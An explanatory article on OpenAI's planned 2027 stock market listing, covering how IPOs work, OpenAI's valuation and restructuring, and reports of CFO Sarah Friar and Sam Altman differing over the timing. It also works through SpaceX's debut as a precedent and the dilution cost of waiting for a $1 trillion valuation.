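# OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027, as its CFO Sarah Friar told staff

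## How a company goes public, and what kind of company OpenAI is

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It is privately held, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange and it does not have to publish its accounts. On 19 August 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if growth held. Companies usually go public through an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, which is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange. Friar described the IPO as "another fundraise", according to Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’*, which relied on a CNBC story with two anonymous sources. An IPO does raise money, but it also involves a legal procedure that lasts months and makes the company's finances public.

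### From the first draft to the first trade

A company that wants to go public first hires underwriters, the investment banks that manage the offering and sell the shares. Charles Schwab's *IPO Basics*, a broker's guide for investors, says the whole process takes several months. The company then writes a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, where possible buyers can read about the business, its finances and its risks. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that a company may not offer shares to the public without a registration statement. The law exempts some private sales.

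The first version is usually a draft that only the SEC sees. This is called a confidential filing, although strictly it is not a filing. Under the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), the draft needs no signatures, and the company pays no fee until it files in public. A statute keeps such drafts confidential for "emerging growth companies", which generally have less than $1.235 billion in revenue. OpenAI is far too big to qualify, so it has to rely on a policy that the SEC's staff introduced in 2017 for larger companies, which offers weaker protection. A company using that policy should request confidential treatment separately, and if it talks publicly about the offering, the SEC may find it harder to refuse a freedom-of-information request for the draft. OpenAI accepted that risk when it announced its confidential filing in June 2026.

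Outsiders learn very little from such an announcement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) listed a share price, a fundraising target, a breakdown of revenue and the formal risk factors as still missing in OpenAI's case. OpenAI also had not decided whether to go public. A confidential filing therefore does not commit a company to listing, and it is weak evidence of whether or when the company will list.

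The SEC's staff read the draft and send comments, and the company responds with an amended draft. The staff look for disclosures that are missing, unclear or against the accounting rules, but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The law firm Orrick tells its clients to expect the first letter 27 to 30 days after the submission and each later one 14 to 16 days after an amendment. A company that received three letters would therefore wait about two months for the SEC, plus the time it took to write its replies. Review at that pace does not delay a listing into the following year unless the questions are unusually hard. The rest of the timetable depends mostly on the company and the market.

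The company must then publish its S-1, together with the first confidential draft and every amendment, at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The SEC's staff kept this rule when they loosened other parts of the procedure in March 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In 2026, members of an SEC committee on small-business finance suggested shortening or dropping the wait, according to Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026). While the rule stands, the public will have at least two weeks' notice before OpenAI starts marketing shares in an ordinary IPO.

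The company and its underwriters market the offering in a roadshow, where they present it to large investors such as mutual funds and pension funds. The underwriters record how many shares each investor would take, and at what price, in a list called the order book. Once the company has resolved the SEC staff's last comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective, as described in the SEC's *Filing Review Process*. After the SEC does so, the sale can go ahead. The underwriters recommend a price and the company decides, but their interests only partly overlap. A high price brings the company more cash and the underwriters a bigger fee, but the underwriters also have to please the clients who buy the shares, and those clients like a price that leaves room for the shares to rise sharply once trading starts.

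Any jump in the share price comes on the first trading day. If a company sells its shares at $100 and they close that day at $130, the extra $30 per share goes to the investors who bought in the offering, not to the company. Most individual investors have to buy at the market price once trading starts, because underwriters tend to give most of an IPO to institutions and wealthy clients. Early prices can also be misleading. Normally only the shares from the offering are on sale at first, so strong demand can push the price up steeply, and underwriters may buy shares for a few days to stop it from falling.

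Supply is small largely because of the lock-up, a period after an IPO in which employees and early investors may not sell their shares. It typically lasts 180 days, and the prospectus must disclose its terms. The law firm Cooley (2025) explains that without a lock-up, existing holders could sell enough shares to depress the price, and new investors would wonder why insiders were selling so soon. The price can also fall when the lock-up ends, and the SEC warns that it may drop even before then because traders expect the sales.

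An IPO therefore benefits different people at different times. Most large offerings consist only of new shares, and the company receives the cash as soon as the sale closes. Existing holders can also sell some of their own shares in the offering if the company registers them, and they keep the proceeds. Other holders can sell on the market later, but usually only after the lock-up ends. An employee whose company lists in mid-March would typically wait until mid-September.

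A listed company can also raise more money later by selling more shares. In April 2026 Friar told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", as quoted in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Rules the SEC proposed in May 2026 would make later share sales easier by letting more public companies use a quicker form. In *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*, Maynard Nexsen expects the rules to apply as early as 2027 if the agency adopts them before the end of 2026.

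### Valuation and run rate

Two figures turn up in nearly every story about OpenAI's finances, and neither is an ordinary accounting number.

A valuation is the price put on the whole company. It comes from multiplying the price of one share by the number of shares, even if only a small part of them changed hands. In a private funding round, where a company sells new shares to selected investors without a public offering, the valuation before the new money is "pre-money" and the valuation after it is "post-money". For OpenAI's round of March 2026 the newsletter The VC Corner gives a pre-money figure of $730 billion, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the rest:

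$730 billion + $122 billion of new money = $852 billion post-money.

The Information stressed at the time that the $122 billion consisted of commitments, so OpenAI did not have that much in hand, let alone $852 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was to pay its $30 billion in three parts by October. Amazon promised $50 billion but paid only $15 billion up front. According to Bloomberg, the other $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. A listing could therefore release that $35 billion as well as bring in new investors.

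The annualized revenue run rate takes the revenue of a recent period and stretches it to a full year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, gives a figure of roughly $50 billion for the end of November 2026. If that rests on a single month, the sum is:

$4.17 billion in one month × 12 = about $50 billion a year.

A quarter with revenue of $12.5 billion would give the same result, and so would a single day at about $137 million. The period matters when a company is growing, because its latest month gives a higher run rate than its latest quarter, and a good day can give an even higher one. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which method it uses. A run rate also assumes that customers will keep paying at the same rate for a year, which they may not. It is useful for following one company over time if the method stays the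 same, but much less useful for comparing two companies.

### The foundation and the corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. Under this "capped-profit" structure, investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in.

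This structure was a poor fit for a stock exchange. An IPO sells identical shares with no cap on their returns. OpenAI's investors instead held claims with capped returns, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had its own terms. It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, which complicated the attempts to restructure, according to The Decoder. An ordinary buyer would probably have struggled to price a share that ranked alongside such claims. Private investors were also losing patience. SoftBank made $22.5 billion conditional on a completed restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

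OpenAI first planned to separate its business from the nonprofit entirely. In May 2025 it switched to a hybrid in which the nonprofit stayed in charge. It reached a provisional deal with Microsoft in September and closed the recapitalization (the exchange of old claims for new ones) on 28 October. OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware had lasted nearly a year and led to several changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted the old restrictions on capital and ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Everyone with a stake now holds the same kind of ordinary stock, which removes the main structural obstacle to a listing.

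The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every member of the corporation's board and can replace directors at any time. It also keeps the committee that oversees safety and security across both bodies. However, the two boards are not very separate. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee and attends the corporation's board meetings without a vote.

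Many founders keep control after an IPO through a special class of stock with extra votes. The SEC cautions in its bulletin that this can make it "difficult, if not impossible" for other shareholders to influence a company. The foundation's rights have much the same effect. The foundation held only 26% of the stock at the closing but chose the whole board. Unless OpenAI changes these terms before it lists, people who buy its shares will share in the profits but have little say over who runs the company.

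At the closing in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It will receive them only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the October 2025 number of shares, that would make the company worth over $5 trillion.

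The present split is less certain. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gives its stake as 27%, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, but values it at $135 billion, the October 2025 price, so the report may be repeating older figures. A shareholder table that circulated online from April 2026 gives the foundation 25.8%. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC thought someone had compiled the table from public filings and trades in existing shares. Both percentages look high for a company that has since sold so much new stock. If the full $122 billion buys new shares at the March price, the new investors will own about 14%, reducing the foundation's stake to roughly 22% and Microsoft's to 23%. The same table shows no shares for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A public S-1 should show the actual holdings.

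### Sarah Friar

Friar became OpenAI's chief financial officer in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). When OpenAI announced her appointment, it tasked the finance team with continuing to fund research and making sure the company could grow with its customer base. Funding research has meant raising very large sums.

Friar had already helped take two companies public. She was chief financial officer of the payments company Square, now Block, and oversaw its IPO in 2015. From 2018 to 2024 she was chief executive of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, which went public in 2021 and trades on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker it took then, KIND. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's biography, *Sarah Friar*, also lists a post as senior vice president of finance and strategy at Salesforce, executive roles at Goldman Sachs, and earlier work for the consultancy McKinsey in London and South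 Africa. She has sat on the board of Walmart, a listed company, since 2018.

Friar oversees OpenAI's financial strategy and operations, so preparing for a listing is largely Friar's job. US law also requires a company's principal financial officer to sign its registration statement, so Friar will have to sign OpenAI's S-1 if Friar is still CFO when the company files it publicly.

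## October 2025 to May 2026: from "not on the cards" to a dispute over the date

Friar was pointing to 2027 almost ten months before the August 2026 meeting. On 30 October 2025, two days after OpenAI closed its recapitalization, Reuters reported in *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) that the company was preparing for an IPO at up to twice its valuation at the time. Its three unnamed sources said OpenAI might file with the SEC as soon as the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising at least $60 billion. Friar had told some associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. The sources also warned that the talks were at an early stage and that the figures and timing could change.

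The filing date and Friar's date were compatible, since a company that files late in 2026 could easily end up listing in 2027.

OpenAI gave no date in public. A spokesperson told Reuters that an IPO was not the company's focus and that it "could not possibly have set a date". In a livestream on 28 October, Altman had called a listing "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". A few days later he said on a podcast that there was no specific plan, according to Fortune (2025).

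Friar went further at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, saying that OpenAI was "not getting ready for an IPO" and that one was "not on the cards right now", as SFist reported. The first remark is hard to reconcile with what Reuters had heard about preparations, but the second is compatible with a listing in 2027, which was still at least 14 months away. US securities law limits how much a company can promote its shares before it files a registration statement, so a CFO has good reason to play down an offering at that stage.

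Altman sounded reluctant in December. "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%," he said on another podcast, according to *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025). He did not know whether OpenAI would list in 2026, but he thought it would have to at some point because it needed a lot of capital and would eventually "cross all of the shareholder limits". US law makes a private company report to the public once it has more than a certain number of shareholders, which removes much of the appeal of staying private.

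Six weeks later, in January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported an earlier date. OpenAI was working toward an IPO in the fourth quarter of that year, the newspaper said, and had begun informal talks with banks and hired finance executives to prepare. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, summarized the report and OpenAI's likely motives. One was to list before Anthropic, its rival and the maker of the Claude models. Few listed companies worked only on AI, so the first big one to list could attract much of the money waiting to be invested in such a company, especially from individuals. Anthropic had also told investors that it might break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI expected to, and OpenAI would look weaker beside a listed competitor that was closer to profit. Nolan added that employees tend to stay when they expect to be able to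 sell their shares soon.

### The $122 billion round

OpenAI planned the IPO in addition to a large private round that it was already negotiating. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion from three investors: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. The round had grown to $122 billion when it closed on 31 March. The extra $12 billion came from Microsoft, many funds and, for the first time, individuals investing through their banks, who put in more than $3 billion, according to OpenAI (2026). The company also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

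Of the $122 billion in commitments, at least $55 billion was to come later:

$122 billion − $35 billion (Amazon) − $20 billion (SoftBank) = $67 billion at most around the closing.

OpenAI may have received even less immediately, because it gave no payment dates for Nvidia or the smaller investors. The immediate amount certainly included Amazon's first payment and SoftBank's first $10 billion, which SoftBank borrowed, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

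A listing mattered to both investors in different ways. SoftBank's other two payments were due on 1 July and 1 October, and a listing could only bring them forward. Its preferred shares would automatically convert into common shares in an IPO, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank expected to have invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI after those payments, for a stake of about 13%. With that much in one private company, some of it borrowed, SoftBank had an obvious interest in holding shares it could sell on an exchange.

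GeekWire found the exact terms of the conditional $35 billion in Amazon's SEC filings. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but either of two events would require it to buy them. If OpenAI reached a certain milestone, which Amazon redacted in the published contract, Amazon had five business days to buy. If OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO and then gave notice, Amazon had until four weeks after the notice or five business days after the public S-1, whichever came later. A confidential filing therefore could not force Amazon to pay until OpenAI published its S-1, but Amazon might have to pay before trading began.

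Amazon's obligation ran until 31 December 2028, so a listing in 2027 would still have released the money. Under the contract, OpenAI's only reason to prefer 2026 was that it would have the cash sooner.

Amazon paid the $35 billion before any listing, sending $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion in July, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026). Amazon did not explain why, The Information noted in a report cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not published an S-1, so the IPO clause cannot have forced the payment. Either OpenAI reached the secret milestone or Amazon chose to buy early. The two separate payments make an early purchase slightly more likely, although a milestone reached in the last days of June could also have split the money across two quarters. OpenAI no longer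 needs a listing to collect the $35 billion, and the round as a whole gave it more freedom over when to list, for as long as the money lasts.

The round also tested individual investors' demand for OpenAI's shares. In April 2026 Friar told CNBC that this demand had been strong and that OpenAI would probably reserve part of its IPO for individuals, according to Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026). This would be a change from the usual practice. Friar did not say how large the reserved part would be, but she pointed to SpaceX, which was planning to set aside about 30% of its IPO for individuals, and said it "helps when you're a consumer brand".

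In the same interview Friar gave easier borrowing as a reason for listing. She expected that a listed OpenAI could more easily raise money through ordinary loans or convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares. "At our scale, raising equity forever doesn't make any sense," she said. Every new share dilutes the existing owners.

### Friar, Altman and the date

The Information had already reported on 5 April that Altman wanted to list as soon as the fourth quarter of 2026, and that Friar had told colleagues earlier in the year that the company would not be ready. Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* quotes the passage. Friar cited the procedural and organizational work that a listing requires, and the risk in OpenAI's compute commitments, its contracts to pay for data centers, chips and cloud capacity in future years. She was not sure that the company would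 need to spend so much on servers, or that its revenue, whose growth was slowing, would cover the cost. All of this came from one person who had spoken to her.

The Information also described a strained working relationship between Altman and Friar. Its sources said he had left her out of some conversations with investors and some important financial meetings. Since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, and no longer to Altman, which is unusual for a CFO. Zitron, a persistent critic of OpenAI, asked the investor Paul Kedrosky about the reported disagreement. Kedrosky could not recall another case of a CFO at a major technology company objecting to its IPO plans.

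The worry about compute is understandable given OpenAI's revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030, or $120 billion a year over five years. In March 2026 its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Revenue would have to be about five times as high to cover the average compute bill alone.

Other counts of the commitments are larger, partly because they cover longer periods. Nolan gives $1.4 trillion by 2033. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note for the financial data firm PitchBook, gives $1.15 trillion across seven suppliers, although the amounts it lists for each add up to about $1.25 trillion. The gap matches the $100 billion by which OpenAI had just extended its cloud contract with Amazon. OpenAI's contract with the cloud company Oracle requires about $60 billion a year from 2027, regardless of OpenAI's sales,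 and Rolfes put OpenAI's total net revenue for 2027 at $53 billion.

On 27 April The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and in sales to businesses. It had also missed a target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Friar had told other leaders she was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Board directors had questioned Altman's search for still more computing power, and other executives were also trying to control costs, according to the opening of the article, reposted as Climateer Investing's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026). The Journal did not name its sources.

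OpenAI's figures support the report's claim about users. In its funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI claimed "more than 900 million" weekly users and expected to reach one billion "soon". If the reported target existed, OpenAI was still up to 10% short of it three months after the deadline. Outsiders cannot check the revenue targets, because OpenAI has published neither the targets nor monthly results. Investors still took the report seriously. Oracle's shares fell 7.7% and SoftBank's fell 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

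Altman and Friar responded together the same day. "This is ridiculous," they said in a statement to Reuters, quoted in AAP's *OpenAI falls short of revenue, user targets* (2026). "We are totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". They had given The Information a similar response three weeks earlier, saying they were "fully aligned" on the importance of compute and had both been "directly involved in every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* quotes part of that statement.

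Altman and Friar were denying a dispute about compute. In the passages that news outlets quoted, they did not mention the IPO date, so they neither confirmed nor denied a disagreement about it. They also did not address whether OpenAI had missed its targets. Rolfes argued from the second statement that when a CEO and CFO feel the need to call a report ridiculous, it is usually close to accurate. That inference is too strong, because the two would have had just as much reason to deny a false report that had knocked billions off their partners' market value.

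Friar addressed the targets on 30 April, telling Bloomberg that "we feel like we're beating our plan at the highest level" (*OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products*, 2026). She added that she did not want to claim "we hit on absolutely everything", because a young business could not forecast every measure perfectly. OpenAI declined to give Bloomberg revenue figures. Friar's answer and the Journal's account could both be true, because a company can miss several monthly targets and still be ahead of its longer-term plan.

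An OpenAI spokesman gave the Journal another possible explanation a day or two later. He said the company had met its first-quarter revenue goals, and that its internal goals differed from the ones its investors knew about, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s CFO Reportedly Wants to Delay the IPO from 2026 to 2027*. Companies often set their staff harder targets than the ones they give to investors. If OpenAI did so, it could have missed its internal targets while meeting the ones it gave investors.

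The same Journal article, a profile of Friar, gave the clearest report of her position, which was that she had "privately suggested waiting until 2027 for an IPO" because OpenAI was not yet ready to meet the reporting standards for public companies. This objection is more practical than the one about compute, since a listed company has to produce reliable accounts every quarter and its CFO answers for them personally. Friar had dealt with these requirements at Square and Nextdoor.

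There was also a serious case for Altman's date. Banks had told both OpenAI and Anthropic that whichever listed first would get to define the new industry, according to the Journal. Rolfes similarly argued that investors would judge every later AI company against the first one to list, and that Anthropic had far smaller commitments and better margins than OpenAI. But Rolfes still thought mid-to-late 2027 was the realistic window for OpenAI, because investors would want to see several more good quarters first.

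The evidence that Friar preferred 2027 comes entirely from unnamed people, but it is fairly good. Reuters's sources gave that year in October 2025, before anyone reported a dispute. The Information's sources said in April that Friar had ruled out 2026, and the Journal's gave 2027 again around the start of May. The same people may have talked to more than one outlet, but the reports are consistent over six months, and Friar's date in them did not change when the company's apparently did. In October she had described 2027 as the company's aim, but by the spring it was her own preference, against the chief executive's. The evidence for the personal side of the story, such as the meetings Friar supposedly missed, is thinner, and the joint statement contradicts some of it.

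### May 2026: preparing to file

Within three weeks of the Journal's profile, the reported date had moved even further from Friar's. On 20 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a confidential filing and hoped to start trading in the fall. The same day, Wang and Shetti of Reuters gave September as the earliest month. Each report relied on one unnamed person. Isaac and Metz, in *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, had two sources for the plan to file.

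A court case helps explain the timing. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, had sued the company for $150 billion and asked the court to undo its conversion to a for-profit structure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*. Few investors would buy shares in a company whose structure a judge might overturn. OpenAI defeated the challenge on 18 May, two days before the reports. Kat Liu of IPOX, a firm that follows new listings, told Reuters that the win had removed a major obstacle and probably gave OpenAI the confidence to move faster.

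The end of the lawsuit did not resolve the two problems that Friar had reportedly raised, the company's accounts and its compute commitments. OpenAI could submit a draft to the SEC in 2026 and still list in 2027, so a plan to file did not mean that Altman had won the argument. The company told Bloomberg only that it regularly looked at "a range of strategic options".

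## June and July 2026: a confidential filing and a choice between price and date

Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026, a few weeks after a private round valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's valuation. Altman, who was at a data center groundbreaking in Michigan that day, said he had "just heard" the news. He said there was a race to build the best technology and business, but that "going public is a financing event" and OpenAI was not focused on its timing, according to Stocktwits' *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Will Go Public When It Makes Sense*. A week later, OpenAI announced its own filing.

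In a short announcement on 8 June, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently" submitted the draft. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It had not decided on timing. A listing might "be a while", because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which OpenAI did not name. The company said the filing gave it "the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best".

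The filing worked like an option because it did not commit OpenAI to a listing. The company could amend the draft, leave it with the SEC or withdraw it. Filing early also let OpenAI start the SEC's review before choosing a date, while a company that chooses a date first still has to get through the review. At the pace that the law firm Orrick describes, the SEC's first letter would arrive in early July, and three rounds of comments could be over by late August if OpenAI replied quickly. OpenAI could then publish the S-1, wait 15 days and start its roadshow. Michael Ashley Schulman of the wealth manager Cerity Partners said OpenAI was "keeping options open", in a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business.

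Keeping the option open took continuing work, because the accounts in a draft go out of date and the finance team and auditors have to keep replacing them. Friar had wanted this sort of preparation. In April she told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune, that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example in how it measured revenue, and said "I want us to be ready". That is compatible with her reported view that the company was not ready yet.

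Altman was more specific with his staff than OpenAI was with the public. In a Slack message, he told them that he expected the company to go public "within the next year". He sent the message on 8 June, the day of the announcement, and The Information published it on 10 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). Taken literally, he expected OpenAI to go public by June 2027. Ten weeks later Friar told staff that it would go public in 2027, which allowed for a date later in the year.

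Altman also told staff that the faster recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, seemed to be coming, the more reason OpenAI might have to delay the listing. Technology and society could shift unpredictably, he said, and the company might be better off private while they did. The cost of computing power, however, could bring the listing forward. OpenAI declined to comment on the message, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*.

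OpenAI's $122 billion private round in the spring was larger than the record IPO that SpaceX was about to attempt (Fortune, 2026). That doesn't support the view of some outsiders that the need for money would decide the matter. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the Associated Press that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs.

### SpaceX's first weeks of trading

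SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI, so its listing was the nearest thing OpenAI had to a precedent. On 11 June it sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The previous record was $29.4 billion, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019. SpaceX's banks also had an option on another 83.3 million shares, worth $11.2 billion at the same price, which probably explains why some later reports put the total at more than $85 billion.

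SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, leaving the company worth more than $2 trillion, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. They reached $225.64 within three trading days, then fell quickly. On 23 June they opened as low as $147.11 before recovering a little, according to Combs (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*. The table adds two later prices, from The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

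| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June (IPO price) | $135.00 | – |
| 12 June (first close) | $160.95 | +19% |
| Mid-June (highest close that month) | $201.80 | +49% |
| 25 June (close) | about $153 | +13% |
| 15 July | $134.00 | −1% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | −6% |

The fall in SpaceX's share price didn't affect the $75 billion the company had raised, but investors' returns depended on when they had bought. On 25 June, those who got shares in the offering were still 13% ahead. Those who bought at the first day's close had lost 5%, and those who bought at the highest close had lost 24%. Most individuals who buy on the market are in one of the two groups that lost money.

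The fall in SpaceX's shares from their peak is weak evidence about OpenAI, because share prices soon after an IPO are a poor guide to what a company is worth. At the end of June, the investors who had paid $75 billion for a small part of SpaceX, an expensive company, had still not lost money. The case for caution became stronger on 15 July, when the shares fell below the IPO price for the first time.

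### The advisers' choice

By then OpenAI's advisers had already cited SpaceX in their arguments. The original report is *OpenAI Leans Toward Waiting Until Next Year for I.P.O.*, a New York Times article of 25 June by Rob Copeland and Mike Isaac. It relied on three people involved in the deliberations, according to a Reuters summary by Babu (2026), *OpenAI leans toward waiting until next year for IPO, NYT reports*. The advisers told executives that OpenAI could either wait until 2027 and list at a valuation of $1 trillion, or accept a lower valuation and list sooner. Altman replied that any change to the trillion-dollar figure was a non-starter.

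OpenAI had been aiming to go public in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and had already hired bankers and lawyers, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. The advisers pointed to SpaceX's falling shares and the volatility of technology stocks. They also doubted that individual investors would show much enthusiasm, although Friar had talked in April of reserving part of the IPO for them.

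The $1 trillion target was 17% above the $852 billion post-money valuation of OpenAI's last round. Quartz (2026) described it as nearly $270 billion above that round's valuation, which makes the increase look bigger because it starts from the pre-money figure of $730 billion. The target would also have put OpenAI just above Anthropic's $965 billion, which may be part of its appeal, although Altman has not explained the figure publicly.

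The reports describe a leaning, and OpenAI confirmed none of it. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report from 26 June that the company had set no date and had not held any pre-IPO meetings with investors. Companies may hold such meetings before they publish an S-1, and usually use them to find out what large investors would pay. If CNBC was right, the advisers were judging demand from market sentiment and from SpaceX, and nobody had yet formally asked investors about OpenAI at $1 trillion. The advisers could not guarantee that price in 2027 either, so OpenAI was choosing between a lower price soon and a chance of a higher one later.

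SoftBank's shareholders reacted as if the delay were certain, and its shares fell by as much as 13% on 26 June. According to Quartz, SoftBank was due to repay a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2027, which it had taken out to pay for its OpenAI investment. An IPO in September 2026 with the usual 180-day lock-up would have let SoftBank start selling OpenAI shares at about that time. A listing in 2027 would come too late for that, although SoftBank could refinance the loan or sell other assets.

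If the reports are right, Altman came to prefer the same year as Friar, but for a different reason. Friar was reportedly concerned about accounts and compute contracts, which take a known kind of work to fix, while Altman was concerned about price. A rising market could therefore bring his date forward, and a poor one in 2027 could push it back again. The target was out of date within three months. By September, OpenAI was in early talks about a private round at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

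### What the higher price was worth

A higher valuation lets a company raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller part of itself. The part it sells is the new money divided by the valuation after the money comes in. Suppose OpenAI wanted to raise $50 billion, and take $850 billion as the price available in 2026:

$50 billion ÷ ($850 billion + $50 billion) = 5.6% of the company

$50 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion + $50 billion) = 4.8% of the company

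Waiting for $1 trillion would therefore save the existing owners about 0.8% of the company, worth roughly $8 billion at the higher valuation. The OpenAI Foundation, if it owned 22% beforehand, would end up with 21.0% instead of 20.8%. The saving is small because an IPO sells only a small part of the company. The other $142 billion or so of the difference in valuation is a paper gain, which the owners can realize only if the shares still trade at that level when they sell.

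The saving has to be set against the cash OpenAI spends while it waits. The company's own projections put its cash burn at about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, according to a July note by Rolfes for PitchBook. If OpenAI listed at the end of March 2027 instead of the end of September 2026, and spent evenly within each year, the extra six months would use up:

$27 billion ÷ 4 + $63 billion ÷ 4 = $22.5 billion

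That is nearly three times the saving, but the two amounts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI would burn the $22.5 billion whether it was listed or not. Waiting only means the money has to come from somewhere other than an IPO. If it comes from cash already in the bank, the direct cost is close to nothing, but OpenAI has less cash in reserve. If OpenAI had to raise it privately at an $852 billion valuation, and could sell only the remaining $27.5 billion of shares at $1 trillion, it would give up about 5.2% of the company in total, losing half of the saving.

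The projections are also uncertain. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so to reach $27 billion for the year it would have to burn an average of $7.8 billion in each of the other three quarters. If spending rises more slowly than planned, waiting to go public would cost less.

A worse market is the bigger danger. If OpenAI waited and its valuation before the new money fell to $700 billion, it would have to sell 6.7% of the company to raise its $50 billion, 1.1 percentage points more than at $850 billion. If the only possible outcomes were $1 trillion and $700 billion, the chance of $1 trillion would have to be above 58% for waiting to reduce the expected dilution. A fall from $850 billion to $700 billion is about 18%, and SpaceX's closing price had dropped by more than that in less than two weeks.

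Dilution alone is therefore a weak reason to hold out for $1 trillion, but Altman may have had others. A listing near $852 billion would give investors who bought in March almost no gain, and it would publicly value OpenAI below Anthropic's private valuation.

### The analysts

Rolfes gave the most detailed case for waiting in the same July note. By 2027 OpenAI might be able to show that businesses brought in as much revenue as consumers, up from a little over 40% in the spring, and that advertising and shopping in ChatGPT had grown from trials into real lines of business. A 2026 prospectus would also have 2025 as its latest full year, when OpenAI had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Anthropic was then telling investors to expect its first operating profit, about $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. This case assumes that the new business arrives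 on schedule and that the stock market stays at least as favorable. Rolfes called waiting a bet on both execution and market timing, and thought AI companies had no special skill at the latter.

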